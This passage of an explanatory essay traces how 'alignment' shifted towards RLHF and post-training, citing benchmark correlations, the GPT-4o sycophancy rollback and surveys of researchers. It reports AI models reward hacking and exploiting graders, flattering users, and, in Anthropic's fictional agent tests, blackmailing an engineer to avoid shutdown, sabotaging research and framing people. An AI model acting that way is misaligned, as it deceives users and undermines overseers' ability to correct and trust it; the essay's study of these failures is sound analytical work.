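If companies had confused a better product with a safer one, their model evaluations should show it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) looked for the conditions that would allow this confusion. They used "safetywashing" to mean presenting a general improvement in ability as progress on safety.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on a dozen tests of ability, including school mathematics, medical questions and common sense. They used principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to find the single combination of scores on which the models differed most. It accounted for about 71% of the variation, and they used each model's position on it as its capability score. Llama 3 70B, for example, scored 4.58, and the smallest Llama 2 chat model scored −1.86. They then ranked the same models by a safety benchmark, scored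 so that higher always meant safer, and measured how closely the two rankings agreed. A correlation of 100% would mean the same order, and −100% the reverse order.

| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Knowing the truth about common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81.2% |
| Quality of conversation, with a model as judge (MT-Bench) | 78.7% |
| Public votes between two anonymous chatbots (Chatbot Arena) | 62.1% |
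| Equal treatment of groups in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Resisting human-written prompts designed to defeat refusals | −31.4% |
| Not repeating the user's own opinion back | −66.8% |
| Lacking knowledge that could help in making biological weapons | −87.5% |

MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena were the two alignment benchmarks in the study. To judge whether their correlations were high, Ren and colleagues measured how well ordinary ability tests agreed with one another, and found an average correlation of 67.5%. MT-Bench was above that average and Chatbot Arena slightly below it. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score by training a bigger model on more data, without doing any specific safety work.

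Ren and colleagues discuss the argument, which they call "business alignment", that the field had reduced human values to preferences, and then to preferences about business tasks such as summarizing and completing code. Dai had written much the same about "product development in disguise". Ren and colleagues list the argument among several "dubious intuitive arguments" on both sides because they distrust arguments without measurements, but their own figures support it rather well.

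The figures don't rule out a separate effect of preference tuning. Companies that can afford the largest models can also afford the most preference data, so a comparison across 26 finished models can't separate the effects of model size and preference data. The InstructGPT comparisons, which held model size constant, had found a large effect from preference tuning. The high correlation isn't a flaw in the benchmark either. Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by what the public likes, which is useful to know, and the ranking misleads only when someone presents it as evidence of safety.

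It is less clear how often companies did that. Ren and colleagues suggest that public relations, the search for grants and the reputation of safety teams all encourage it, but they didn't count cases. Their clearest example is BBQ, a test of bias that includes some easy questions to check reading comprehension. Google DeepMind reported its models' results on those questions as a safety measure. Companies' use of preference scores has a simpler explanation than confusion or deceit. The scores are cheap to collect and predict what customers will like, so companies would have used them whatever they were called.

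The results in the lower half of the table differ too much to be grouped under the single word "alignment". As models became more capable, they got better at conversation, but their resistance to misuse tended to decline somewhat and they became more prone to agreeing with the user. A company that tracked alignment by MT-Bench alone would have seen steady progress even as its models became more inclined to flatter.

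## 2024 to 2026: teaching turns to "post-training", and new results test the earlier lesson

In August 2024 Andrej Karpathy, whose talk had introduced many developers to RLHF the year before, argued that it was hardly reinforcement learning. In *RLHF is just barely RL* (2024), a long post on X, he imagined using it to train AlphaGo, DeepMind's champion Go program. The real AlphaGo played games and learned from whether it won. With RLHF, people would choose the board position they preferred from each pair they were shown. A reward model would learn from perhaps 100,000 of these choices to imitate what Karpathy called their "vibe check", and the program would learn to make moves that the reward model scored highly.

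Karpathy expected this to fail, because a position that people like may still lose the game. Worse, the program would soon find odd positions that the reward model scored highly. He thought the reward models for chatbots had the same weakness. A chatbot might start answering many prompts with "The the the the the the" because its reward model rated that excellent. Engineers can add such answers to the training data, but the chatbot then finds others, so the engineers have to stop training after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

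Karpathy still considered RLHF worth doing because, as he had said in 2023, judging an answer is easier than writing one. But he said its target was a stand-in for solving problems correctly and measured only "what looks good to humans". The post presents this oversight problem purely as a limit on ability and doesn't mention alignment or safety. The Decoder reported the post under the heading "RLHF is more about mimicking human preferences than actually solving problems", and Willison (2024), a software developer with a popular blog, quoted it on 8 August. Engineers were hearing from someone they trusted that human approval is a poor target because it limits what models can do.

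### Rewards that a program can check

Karpathy wrote that nobody had convincingly shown real reinforcement learning for language models "in an open domain, at scale", because nobody knew how to calculate an objective reward for a summary or a joke. Developers avoided this problem by choosing tasks whose rewards are easy to calculate. In autumn 2024 Lambert and his colleagues at the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit research institute, released Tülu 3, an openly documented recipe for turning a base model into an assistant. According to Lambert's *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (2026), the recipe used about a million examples for supervised fine-tuning, about a million comparisons for DPO, and about 10,000 prompts for a new final stage, which the team called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The Chinese company DeepSeek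 made the method famous in January 2025 with R1, a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers.

For a mathematics problem, a program compares the model's final answer with the correct one. For code, it runs tests. A success might score 1 and a failure 0. People don't have to compare answers, and there is no reward model with errors to exploit. The reinforcement learning algorithm can stay much the same, since it only needs a number for each answer.

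In the earlier example of the file-access repair, mistaken raters led the trained model to write the flawed version 95% of the time. Suppose a program tests the repairs instead, and gives a reward of 1 to any repair that opens a file in /safedir and refuses one in an unrelated folder. Both versions pass, so the model keeps writing them equally often. If an engineer adds a test with a file in /safedir_private, the flawed version's reward drops to 0. By the earlier formula, with λ again at 0.5, the model then writes the careful version about 7.4 times (e^(1/0.5)) as often as the flawed one, or 88% of the time. A repair that mishandled symbolic links would still earn a reward of 1 until somebody added a test for them.

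A checkable reward measures only what its test covers. In Wen and colleagues' experiment on misleading programs, the model earned such a reward by passing two easy tests. Lambert's 2026 slides label the reward in RLHF "proxy" and the checkable kind "exact". "Exact" is accurate for a sum but overstates how well tests measure a program. Lambert corrects this impression in a lecture from his own course, *Over-Optimization and RLHF’s Bad Reputation*, where he warns that models trained at scale on checkable tasks now exploit the graders and testing software instead of solving the task.

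The main practical advantage is that training can continue for much longer. Lambert's institute trained a later open model, Olmo 3.1, with reinforcement learning for about 28 days on 224 chips, and its scores were still rising when the team had to stop. DeepSeek used 147,000 chip-hours on reinforcement learning for R1, about 5% of what it had used for pretraining, compared with under 2% for InstructGPT.

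By the end of 2025 this had changed the standard account of how to make a chatbot. In *2025 LLM Year in Review*, Karpathy (2025) writes that the "stable and proven recipe" at the start of that year was still pretraining, supervised fine-tuning and RLHF, then describes training on verifiable rewards as the new major stage. But nobody had answered his question about how to score a joke, and developers still relied on human preferences for such tasks.

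### Post-training

As the stages multiplied, "post-training" became the usual name for everything done to a model after pretraining. RLHF Book, the web edition of Lambert's textbook, divides it into supervised fine-tuning for format and basic instruction-following, preference tuning for style and "subtle human preferences", and training with checkable rewards for tasks with right answers.

Raschka's writing shows how the emphasis moved. In 2023, he taught the last stage of making a chatbot under the name "Alignment". *The State Of LLMs 2025* (Raschka, 2025) summarized each year's focus as a technique: RLHF with PPO for 2022, a less resource-intensive form of supervised fine-tuning for 2023, extra training between pretraining and post-training for 2024, and checkable rewards with GRPO, a newer reinforcement learning algorithm, for 2025.

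The new tasks probably contributed to this as much as the new word did. The 2022 Hugging Face post had brought in "complex human values" because no formula captures good writing. A formula can check a sum, so a teacher explaining how to reward a correct one has no need to ask whose values the answer reflects. According to Lambert, many people in 2024 already saw RLHF as one of several tools, and one that a developer might not even need. He told an audience in March 2026 that human preferences were still in use but had moved "out of the central gaze of the industry".

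"Post-training" is a more accurate name than "alignment" for a stage of production, because it refers only to when the training happens. It doesn't suggest to engineers that a model is safe once they finish that stage. But "alignment", however loosely the term was used, at least invited people to ask what the model was aligned with.

### Lambert's second account of RLHF

Lambert co-wrote the Hugging Face post with three others, so his book also revises what he taught in 2022. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Basics* (Lambert, 2024), a draft from 13 August 2024, already called RLHF an important "technical and storytelling tool". Lambert kept the phrase in the April 2025 edition, and Manning published a printed version in July 2026. The phrase fits because companies and teachers also used RLHF to explain why chatbots had suddenly become useful.

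The book's introduction gives the engineering version of that story. Lambert writes that RLHF arose mainly to solve problems that are hard to specify, and that the field began by asking whether simple preferences could guide a system through hard problems. In his list of early applications, he puts "alignment" in quotation marks, next to summarizing and following instructions. In his March 2026 lecture, he answers the question "Why did people make RLHF?" in similar terms, saying that what people want from a language model is often implicit: "follow intent, be helpful, be harmless". These are the first two aims. He concludes that RLHF can optimize "behavior we can evaluate", which he presents as the method's strength but which also accurately describes its limit.

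Lambert gives more of the history in the chapter on over-optimization, where he writes that industrial RLHF has expanded well beyond "the original notion of alignment that motivated the invention of RLHF". He also says that fewer people now think of RLHF and post-training as mainly about safety, by which he means which requests a model refuses. He notes that the industry has settled on a narrower set of harms since Llama 2, which wouldn't help to "kill" a Linux process.

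He then explains that pushing a model too hard towards a learned reward can make it misaligned, by which he means less suited to the needs of its users and of society. His main example is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. He expects the consequences to grow as society comes to depend on these models, and the alignment goals of RLHF to become more important again. This warning is more serious than anything in the 2022 post, but it concerns models that serve people badly. A learner would have to look elsewhere for the idea of a system that pursues its own goals.

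In the book, Lambert also rejects the LIMA paper's theory that alignment mostly selects a format. His evidence is a small open model, OLMoE, whose average score on a set of popular benchmarks rose from 35 to 48 when his institute redid the post-training and kept most of the pretraining unchanged. He thinks a few thousand examples can change a model's style, but that far more data can change what it can do.

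Lambert ends the new introduction by asking how to "map the complexities of human values and objectives" into everyday systems, and calls RLHF a lens for studying the question. This is a better description of what anyone has achieved than the 2022 post gave. Manning, the publisher, is less careful, telling buyers that RLHF helped make models "more useful, helpful, and aligned with human expectations".

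### The update that flattered its users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI replaced the version of GPT-4o behind ChatGPT with a new one. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. The new version flattered people, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Lambert's students see the model reply "That's incredibly powerful" to a user who claimed to feel like both "god" and a "prophet".

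OpenAI watched for two days as complaints came in. Late on Sunday it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours.

According to VentureBeat (2025), OpenAI published a short explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April. The company said that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and neglected how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. It promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose between personalities. OpenAI gave the details on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

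OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, which reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful, safe, consistent with the company's written rules and popular with users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes involved the model's memory of past conversations and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone, but the company believed that together they had weakened the main reward, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

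OpenAI gave no figures, but invented ones show how this can happen. Suppose the main reward is 1.0 for a frank answer and 0.4 for a flattering one, while the reward from thumbs ratings is 0.2 for the frank answer and 0.9 for the flattering one. If the thumbs reward counts for half as much as the main reward, the frank answer totals 1.1 and the flattering one 0.85. If they count equally, the totals are 1.2 and 1.3, so training pushes the model towards flattery even though each reward still scores the answers as before.

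Before the launch, OpenAI ran its usual tests of mathematics, coding and conversation, and the results looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users. A small group of ordinary users tried the update and seemed to like it. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but nobody had asked them to look for sycophancy, and several were more concerned about its tone. No test required for the launch measured sycophancy, although the company's rules discouraged it and its researchers were studying related problems. OpenAI chose to go with the users' approval over the experts' unease, and later wrote that "this was the wrong call".

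Approval helped train the update and then served as the evidence for releasing it, so the test had the same weakness as the training. Anyone who equates approval with alignment will have the same problem, because a model that has learned to please people will also please the people who test it.

This failure was easier to catch than most oversight failures. Users who enjoyed a single flattering answer still noticed the pattern over a weekend and complained, which they would not have done about a hidden flaw in a repaired program. The episode is also poor evidence against RLHF as a whole, because another reward in the same training had been restraining the flattery. It shows that the balance between rewards matters and that a company can upset it without noticing.

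*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, a mathematical analysis from 2026, finds that, to a first approximation, training makes a model more sycophantic when the reward model gives higher scores, on average, to answers that endorse the user's belief. Even a modest bias can have this effect. If half of a model's answers agree with the user, and the reward model scores each of those 0.4 higher than the rest, then with λ at 0.5 the share that agree rises to 69% under the formula for the ideal trained model.

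Meta had a related embarrassment the same month. It announced its Llama 4 model with a second place on Chatbot Arena, the public voting site that Ren and colleagues had classed as an alignment benchmark the year before. As Lambert tells his students, the version on the site was specially tuned to appeal to voters, with long, enthusiastic answers full of emojis. The model Meta released ranked far lower on the site.

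People who taught and wrote for developers described the GPT-4o episode as a lapse in quality. In the newsletter article *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, DeepLearning.AI, the school behind the most popular RLHF course, blamed poor quality control "during the alignment process". Willison (2025), in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, compared OpenAI's second report to a good account of a service outage, except that the fault was "an AI personality bug". They had some reason to see it this way, because OpenAI restored the old version, added tests for sycophancy and promised to block future launches over faults in behaviour, including deception, even when users liked the model.

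### How far alignment training carries over

OpenAI could test for flattery once it knew what to look for. Developers also need to know how a model will behave in situations that neither its training nor its tests covered. In 2025 Anthropic tested models from several companies as agents using software tools in fictional dilemmas, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) traced the behaviour in Anthropic's Claude 4 models largely to a gap in training. Nearly all the data meant to make the models helpful, honest and harmless was ordinary RLHF conversation without tool use, which had been enough for a chatbot. When placed in a dramatic scene as an agent, the model seemed to fall back on its pretraining and continue the story as a lot of science fiction does, with the AI turning on people. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved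 more often when the AI in the scene had a name other than Claude. This fits the view, popular in the shoggoth discussions of 2023, that tuning teaches a model to play one character and leaves others available.

The team gave Claude Sonnet 4 various kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved in three tests where it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

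| Extra training | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the model behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| Almost three times as much of the same data | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same kind of advice, without a final rewrite to fit Anthropic's principles | 19% |

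Training the model on thousands of good decisions in very similar situations helped surprisingly little. Using the reward model from Claude's RLHF to pick the examples helped even less, because that model was bad at evaluating such situations. Explanations helped far more. The advice data consisted only of people asking what they should do, with no tools and no dilemmas for the AI, yet it matched the best result with about one twenty-eighth as much text.

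Kutasov and colleagues then ran an automated audit of many other kinds of behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests had not improved the audit results, while the model trained on advice did best. Anthropic had used the narrower method on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which it released. That model almost never resorted to blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations more often than its successors. Training directly on a test is therefore risky, because the score improves while most of the problem remains.

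Training on other material also carried over to new situations. Documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) and stories about admirable AIs together cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. Adding tool descriptions to the old harmlessness exercises also helped, even though the tools were no use for the requests.

Lambert's book teaches a different rule, that reinforcement learning carries over to new situations better than imitation does. He describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues in which a model learned to navigate city streets using compass directions and then had to use left and right instead. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on the left-and-right version from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised training reduced it to 1.3%. But Kutasov's advice data worked through supervised training, so for ethical behaviour, the content of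 the examples may matter at least as much as the algorithm.

Newer models keep failing in new ways. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

These results count against the idea that alignment is a stage a model completes. Training models to behave well in conversation did not reliably make them behave well when carrying out tasks, and teaching them to do so took different data. Even the best results do not address the problem of overseeing behavior that people cannot easily judge, because anyone who reads the transcript can see that blackmail is wrong.

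### What newcomers now read

Recent teaching material describes the weaknesses of RLHF better than the explainers of 2023 did, but it uses the word "alignment" just as inconsistently. An undated review of the InstructGPT paper from freeCodeCamp, a free site for people learning to program, uses the word for following instructions, for being helpful, honest and harmless, and for safety. The review says that language models "became capable before they became aligned", and that the paper marks the beginning of modern safety engineering in leading models. It also credits InstructGPT with learning to refuse harmful requests, although Ouyang and colleagues had written that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was how readily it followed harmful instructions.

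The review gives a good list of limitations, including sycophancy, excessive refusals and the fact that labelers' preferences are not universal values. It also warns that a model may learn behaviours that "look aligned to evaluators" while hiding deeper problems. This is close to the oversight problem, but the list doesn't cover what such hidden problems could mean in a much more capable system.

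*RLHF*, from Daily Dose of DS, a newsletter for data scientists, combines the first two aims in one sentence, saying that RLHF turns a text-completion engine into something that follows instructions, avoids harmful output and feels useful. It says the accompanying course will make "the ongoing alignment conversation far more concrete" by explaining problems such as reward hacking and sycophancy. The course calls reward hacking the "central failure mode" of RLHF. The third aim also depends on that failure, so a student of this course would be better prepared for the safety literature than most readers of the 2023 explainers were.

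Other teaching material uses "alignment" even more narrowly. The Neural Maze's *The RLHF Landscape*, an undated newsletter article, defines "the alignment problem" as the gap between technically correct output and output that a person would prefer. In a set of university slides, Waterloo NLP calls keeping a model's answers varied "the hardest part of alignment". Osterrieder's *RLHF* (2026), a ten-minute undergraduate lecture, teaches that RLHF aligns financial models so that their advice complies with regulations. All three uses make sense in a lesson on tuning, but a student who met the word only there would be puzzled to hear that alignment might decide whether humanity survives.

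### Does the loose word make AI seem safer?

*Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* argues that this confusion is dangerous because it always errs towards reassurance. The essay is by a researcher who worked on preventing AI catastrophes for years before most of the field took the subject seriously. In its account, "alignment" first meant building an AI that people could safely trust with power. The term gained a practical use with GPT-3, which could already do many tasks but had to learn to act as if it wanted to follow instructions. Researchers soon used the word for getting language models to do what people want, which also depends on the models' abilities.

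The essay describes several ways that calling a model "aligned" gives false comfort. A company may mean only that the model seems aligned to its own researchers, who have no reliable way to check. The word suggests that alignment is complete, when every existing model sometimes misbehaves and nobody knows how much misbehaviour would be acceptable in a more powerful one. It covers both a tool that follows instructions and an agent with values good enough to be left in charge, which is much harder to build. It encourages people to expect that present methods will work on a superintelligence. It also makes a technical success sound like a good future, although an AI could faithfully serve a company that cares only about profit, or a small group planning a coup.

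The experiments on Claude support the point about checking, because the model got a near-perfect score on one test but still misbehaved elsewhere. The GPT-4o update also looked good on nearly every measure OpenAI had.

Like Christiano earlier, the essay treats alignment as a question of what an AI is trying to do, separate from its abilities. Both also deny that solving alignment would guarantee good outcomes, because the people in control may have bad purposes. But the essay says the word "alignment" was invented for the problem of existential safety, while Christiano maintained that it had never meant only that. Russell's and MIRI's early use of the word favours Christiano's account.

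Loose use of the word "alignment" doesn't always reassure people. Hartford and other critics of chatbot refusals used it to mean censorship, which made them hostile to it. Even specialists who use the word loosely may not intend to reassure anyone. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay that began as a document for Anthropic's staff, says that most current language models are "pretty well aligned". Readers who see the title can tell that the writer means two different things, but the phrase misleads when someone repeats it without the title.

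## What surveys and practitioners' own writing show they believed

Nobody seems to have published a survey of what a large number of engineers think "alignment" means and whether they believe RLHF makes a catastrophe less likely. Such a survey would be needed to learn whether the loose use of "alignment" misled them. Existing surveys mostly reached academic researchers and covered related topics. A few engineers and data scientists also posted their notes online while they were learning RLHF.

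### What Field's respondents knew

Field (2025), *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, came closest. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.) Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, and got 111 responses. The list also included about 100 doctoral students, some 20 LinkedIn contacts and the fellows of an AI safety programme in Cambridge.

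Of the respondents, 66% were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers. Those percentages fit a total of 86 people better than 111, so probably 14 of them worked in industry.

Respondents rated how well they knew several terms, on a five-point scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well":

| Term | Meaning | Never heard of it, or only heard of it | Know it well or fairly well |
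|---|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | Making AI systems reliably pursue human values and interests | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | Controlling and evaluating AI systems as they become more capable than people | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | The tendency of intelligent agents to pursue the same subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their main goal | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Having AI pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | 77% | 8% |

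Field writes in the abstract that only 21% of respondents had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results, 21% is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. The table shows that 63% knew nothing about it beyond the name, so at least 37% must have heard of it.

People can also know an idea without knowing its name. Of the same respondents, 43% were unfamiliar with "empirical risk minimization", the textbook term for choosing the model with the smallest average error on its training data. Most people who train models do this routinely. And 51% agreed that sufficiently advanced AIs will develop drives towards self-preservation and control, although far fewer knew the term for that argument.

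The reverse problem matters more here, because Field asked people to rate their own knowledge of "the AI alignment problem", and we can't tell from a rating which problem they had in mind. Someone who had learned from the AWS course that a model is aligned once it passes a threshold for helpfulness could honestly have answered "know it well". At least half of those who claimed to know the alignment problem did not claim to know scalable oversight equally well. One possible explanation is that many of them had learned about alignment as a way to improve chatbots, but they might also have known the oversight problem by another name.

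### Tools and agents

Respondents then rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the averages for five of them:

| Statement | Industry | Academics | Safety researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 3.57 | 3.27 | 1.57 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 3.50 | 3.09 | 2.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 2.71 | 2.93 | 1.29 |
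| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.71 | 3.95 | 4.71 |
| Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time | 1.86 | 2.29 | 2.14 |

The industry averages are all exact multiples of 1/14, which supports the estimate of 14 people. If one of them had changed a 5 to a 1 on the first statement, the average would have dropped by 0.29, almost the whole difference between industry and academia. The difference between industry and the safety researchers is much too large for one changed answer to explain. But most of the safety researchers came from a fellowship for people who work on AI risk, so they were unlikely to call the risk overstated.

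Respondents in industry leaned towards thinking that the risks are overstated, but also that researchers should be concerned about them. They rejected the idea that safety work wastes time more firmly than the safety researchers did. Across the whole sample, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them. These figures add up to 120%, so at least 20% of respondents must have agreed with both statements.

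Field describes two world views. In one, AI is a "controllable tool" that has no goals of its own and that people can switch off, and warnings of catastrophe are exaggerated. In the other, AI is an "uncontrollable agent" that will come to want to preserve itself, and researchers should worry. Field identified these views from answers that tended to go together, with correlations of 0.25 or more. The views are clusters of opinions, and one person can hold some of each, as the overlap just described shows.

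People who held the "tool" view also tended to know less about AI safety. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well, 15% agreed that we can always turn off a badly behaved AI, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it.

The correlation can't establish that, because worry can lead people to read about safety as easily as reading can lead them to worry. Some people also read and worry about safety as part of their job. The safety researchers' averages are consistent with a group of seven, and an average of 1.29 is too low for any of the seven to have agreed that we can always turn AIs off. If 20 respondents (about 23% of 86) knew scalable oversight well, and the seven were among them, then excluding the seven would change the share who agreed from three of 20 to three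 of 13, or 23%. The gap would shrink from 26 points to 18 and would depend on the answers of 13 people.

Field also ran a small experiment, which is better evidence about cause. Each respondent read one of four passages, chosen at random. Stuart Russell's passage was about machines that pursue the wrong goal, Bill Joy's was about dangerous technologies, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's was about very rapid progress in AI. The fourth was a magazine article that mentioned neither superhuman AI nor extinction. Opinions shifted slightly towards concern, but not enough to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading teaches little, and only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

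Field didn't ask respondents how they had learned about RLHF, so the survey can't show that courses and blog posts made anyone less familiar with the risks or less concerned about them.

### What researchers thought before ChatGPT

Complaints that practitioners were unconcerned about AI alignment predate the teaching of RLHF. *On the Ethics of Building AI in a Responsible Manner* (2020) described them as "either oblivious to the AI-alignment problem" or apparently indifferent to it. The paper was mainly a mathematical argument about which algorithms are dangerous, so its description of practitioners is another opinion, not a measurement.

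Vael Gates collected better evidence in February and March 2022, as OpenAI was introducing InstructGPT. For *Interviews*, Gates spoke with 97 AI researchers about the future of the field and its risks. Gates picked 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers to two leading conferences. About two-thirds worked in universities and about a fifth in industry. In all, 76% had heard of AI safety but only 41% of AI alignment.

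Gates presented interviewees with the argument that highly intelligent systems will fail to optimize exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. At some point in the conversation, 55 people called the argument valid and 58 called it invalid or gave a reason to doubt it, so a fair number did both. Thirty of the 55 had never heard of AI alignment. Interviewees who had heard of it were only a little more likely to accept the argument.

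One common objection was that people would test AI systems and catch any problems before release. Another was that ordinary progress in AI would solve the problem. The oversight problem directly challenges the first objection, because testers can't catch a flaw they can't recognize. Researchers were already relying on testing nine months before ChatGPT came out, so later explainers that left out the oversight problem didn't create this assumption, but they missed a chance to correct it.

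The interviews also have weaknesses. Gates sometimes skipped questions that seemed likely to annoy a sceptical interviewee, and one assistant sorted most of the answers into categories without a systematic second check. When Gates contacted the researchers again five or six months later, 51% reported a lasting effect on their beliefs and 15% reported doing something new at work because of the interview. They may have overstated these effects because they were reporting to the project that had interviewed them. Still, the responses suggest that a long conversation can have more effect than the short passages in Field's experiment.

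Two-thirds of Field's respondents knew at least a little about the alignment problem, so the term had probably spread since 2022. The two surveys' respondents differ too much for an exact comparison, and neither survey recorded whether people had learned the term from warnings about catastrophe or lessons about chatbots.

### Asking about the problem without relying on the word

A survey can avoid this difficulty by describing the problem. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey that did this in October 2023, after ten months of blog posts and talks about RLHF. AI Impacts, an organization that studies the long-term risks of AI, ran the survey and offered $50 to people who had published at any of six leading venues. Of these, 2,778 (15%) replied.

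Some respondents read a summary of Russell's argument that a very capable AI would do exactly what people ask for, which may not be what they want. Of these, 41% considered this a very important problem and another 13% considered it among the most important in the field. Most (57%) expected it to be harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think that working on it today was more valuable than other work.

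Even when a survey describes the problem, respondents may read it in the narrow sense. An engineer who has seen a language model earn high rewards for gibberish has already had a model do what she specified instead of what she wanted. She could call that an important problem without thinking of catastrophe.

Grace and colleagues separately asked how likely future AI is to cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The median answer was 5%, in both industry and academia. Another group gave a median of 10% when the question specified that the cause would be people's inability to control the AI. A disaster with one particular cause can't be likelier than a disaster with any cause, so the wording evidently affects the answers, and the figures are rough.

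Critics also objected to the wording. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the researcher Thomas Dietterich complained that many questions took the perspective of people worried about extinction. Some asked respondents to assume that somebody will eventually build a machine that outperforms people at every task, a premise not every researcher accepts. This is a fair objection to the probabilities, but a weaker one to the questions about Russell's argument, because respondents could reject the argument.

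A table in the survey's appendix overstates the link between thinking about smarter-than-human machines and worrying about them. It reports that 71% of people who had thought a lot about such machines gave extremely bad outcomes more than a 10% chance, against 34% of those who had thought little. The 71% can't be right, because another table gives a median of 5% for people who had thought more, and if 71% of them had answered above 10%, the median would be above 10% too. Most likely, two numbers for that group, 71% and 41%, were swapped. The correct comparison would then be 41% against 34%, a much weaker link. Grace and colleagues also warn that people may think more about the subject because they are already concerned.

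*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analysed answers to a University College London survey from 4,260 researchers who had recently published AI papers. They responded in June and July 2024. Asked what worried them most about AI, 3.4% named existential risk and 4.0% named alignment and control. Malicious use was the most common answer, at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and the effect on jobs.

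The two surveys' results are compatible, because someone can put the chance of extinction at 5% and still worry most about fake news, which is already happening. O'Donovan's question measures what comes to mind first, while Grace's measures what people will concede when asked about extinction.

O'Donovan and colleagues had far more respondents from outside universities than Field did, with almost a quarter working in industry or the public sector. Researchers at companies were more likely than the others to think that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and more of them named hype as their main worry (7%, against 4%). But about the same share of researchers in companies and universities worried most about existential risk, according to Responsible AI UK's article on the survey, *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*

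### Surveys of people who build things

All of these respondents, apart from some of Field's, had written research papers, unlike most engineers who use language models. Surveys that do reach these engineers have concentrated on other subjects. In *Ethics Practices in AI Development*, Baldwin (2025) asked 414 people in 43 countries, including developers, managers, testers and security specialists, how well they knew ethical principles and government initiatives. The 2025 survey in the Institute for Ethical AI & Machine Learning's *State of Production ML reports* covered the tools, infrastructure and working practices of 135 people who build or run machine learning systems.

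Recent surveys about catastrophe have polled experts instead. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists, who rated 24 risks in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a greater than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years if nothing changed. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or financial losses of more than $100 billion. Like "alignment", the word has no settled meaning, so a survey that used both without defining them would be hard to interpret.

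### What learners wrote down

Public notes show more directly what people took from a lesson. Two sets cover the AWS course, one by Clare Huang, a data scientist and atmospheric scientist (*Generative AI with LLMs Week 3 (1)*), and a longer one titled *Week 3 Part 1*. In separate blog posts from September 2023, Leon Ericsson summarized the InstructGPT paper, and Ibrahim Cikrikcioglu wrote a 43-minute guide to RLHF after working through the code of open-source libraries line by line.

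| Notes or post | What RLHF is for | Caveats that the writer kept |
|---|---|---|
| Huang | Helpful and relevant answers, less harm | Models can cheat the reward; human feedback takes huge effort; a helpful model may reveal harmful information |
| *Week 3 Part 1* | Useful answers, less harm and toxicity | Labelers can misunderstand the task, so instructions must be clear; human effort is limited |
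| Ericsson | Following instructions "helpfully and safely" | The values are those of one group of people, for one application; some benchmark scores fall |
| Cikrikcioglu | Turning a text predictor into a chatbot | Large updates can damage the model |

Three of the four rows combine instruction-following or helpfulness with harmlessness, and the fourth mentions only the ability to chat. None of the writers lists preventing catastrophe as a purpose of RLHF.

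Huang lists the desired qualities as "Helpful? Honest? Harmless?" The sections on collecting human feedback, training the reward model and tuning with it each contain only the note "(back later)", except that the first also lists two papers. The sections on PPO, reward hacking and Constitutional AI are much fuller. The notes are thinnest at the step where a person reads an answer and judges it, which is where the oversight problem arises. This gap doesn't show much, since anyone taking notes skips what seems easy, but judging answers does seem easy beside the mathematics of PPO.

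*Week 3 Part 1* records an example in which the reward model scores one answer 0.24 and another −0.53. The notes call the first "more aligned" and the second "less aligned". Here alignment is a property of a single answer that a program can calculate. Huang, however, used "an aligned model" for the model in the course's WiFi example, which gives away harmful information. A reader of both sets of notes could conclude that a model can be aligned and harmful at once, which is true if "aligned" only means "trained with this method".

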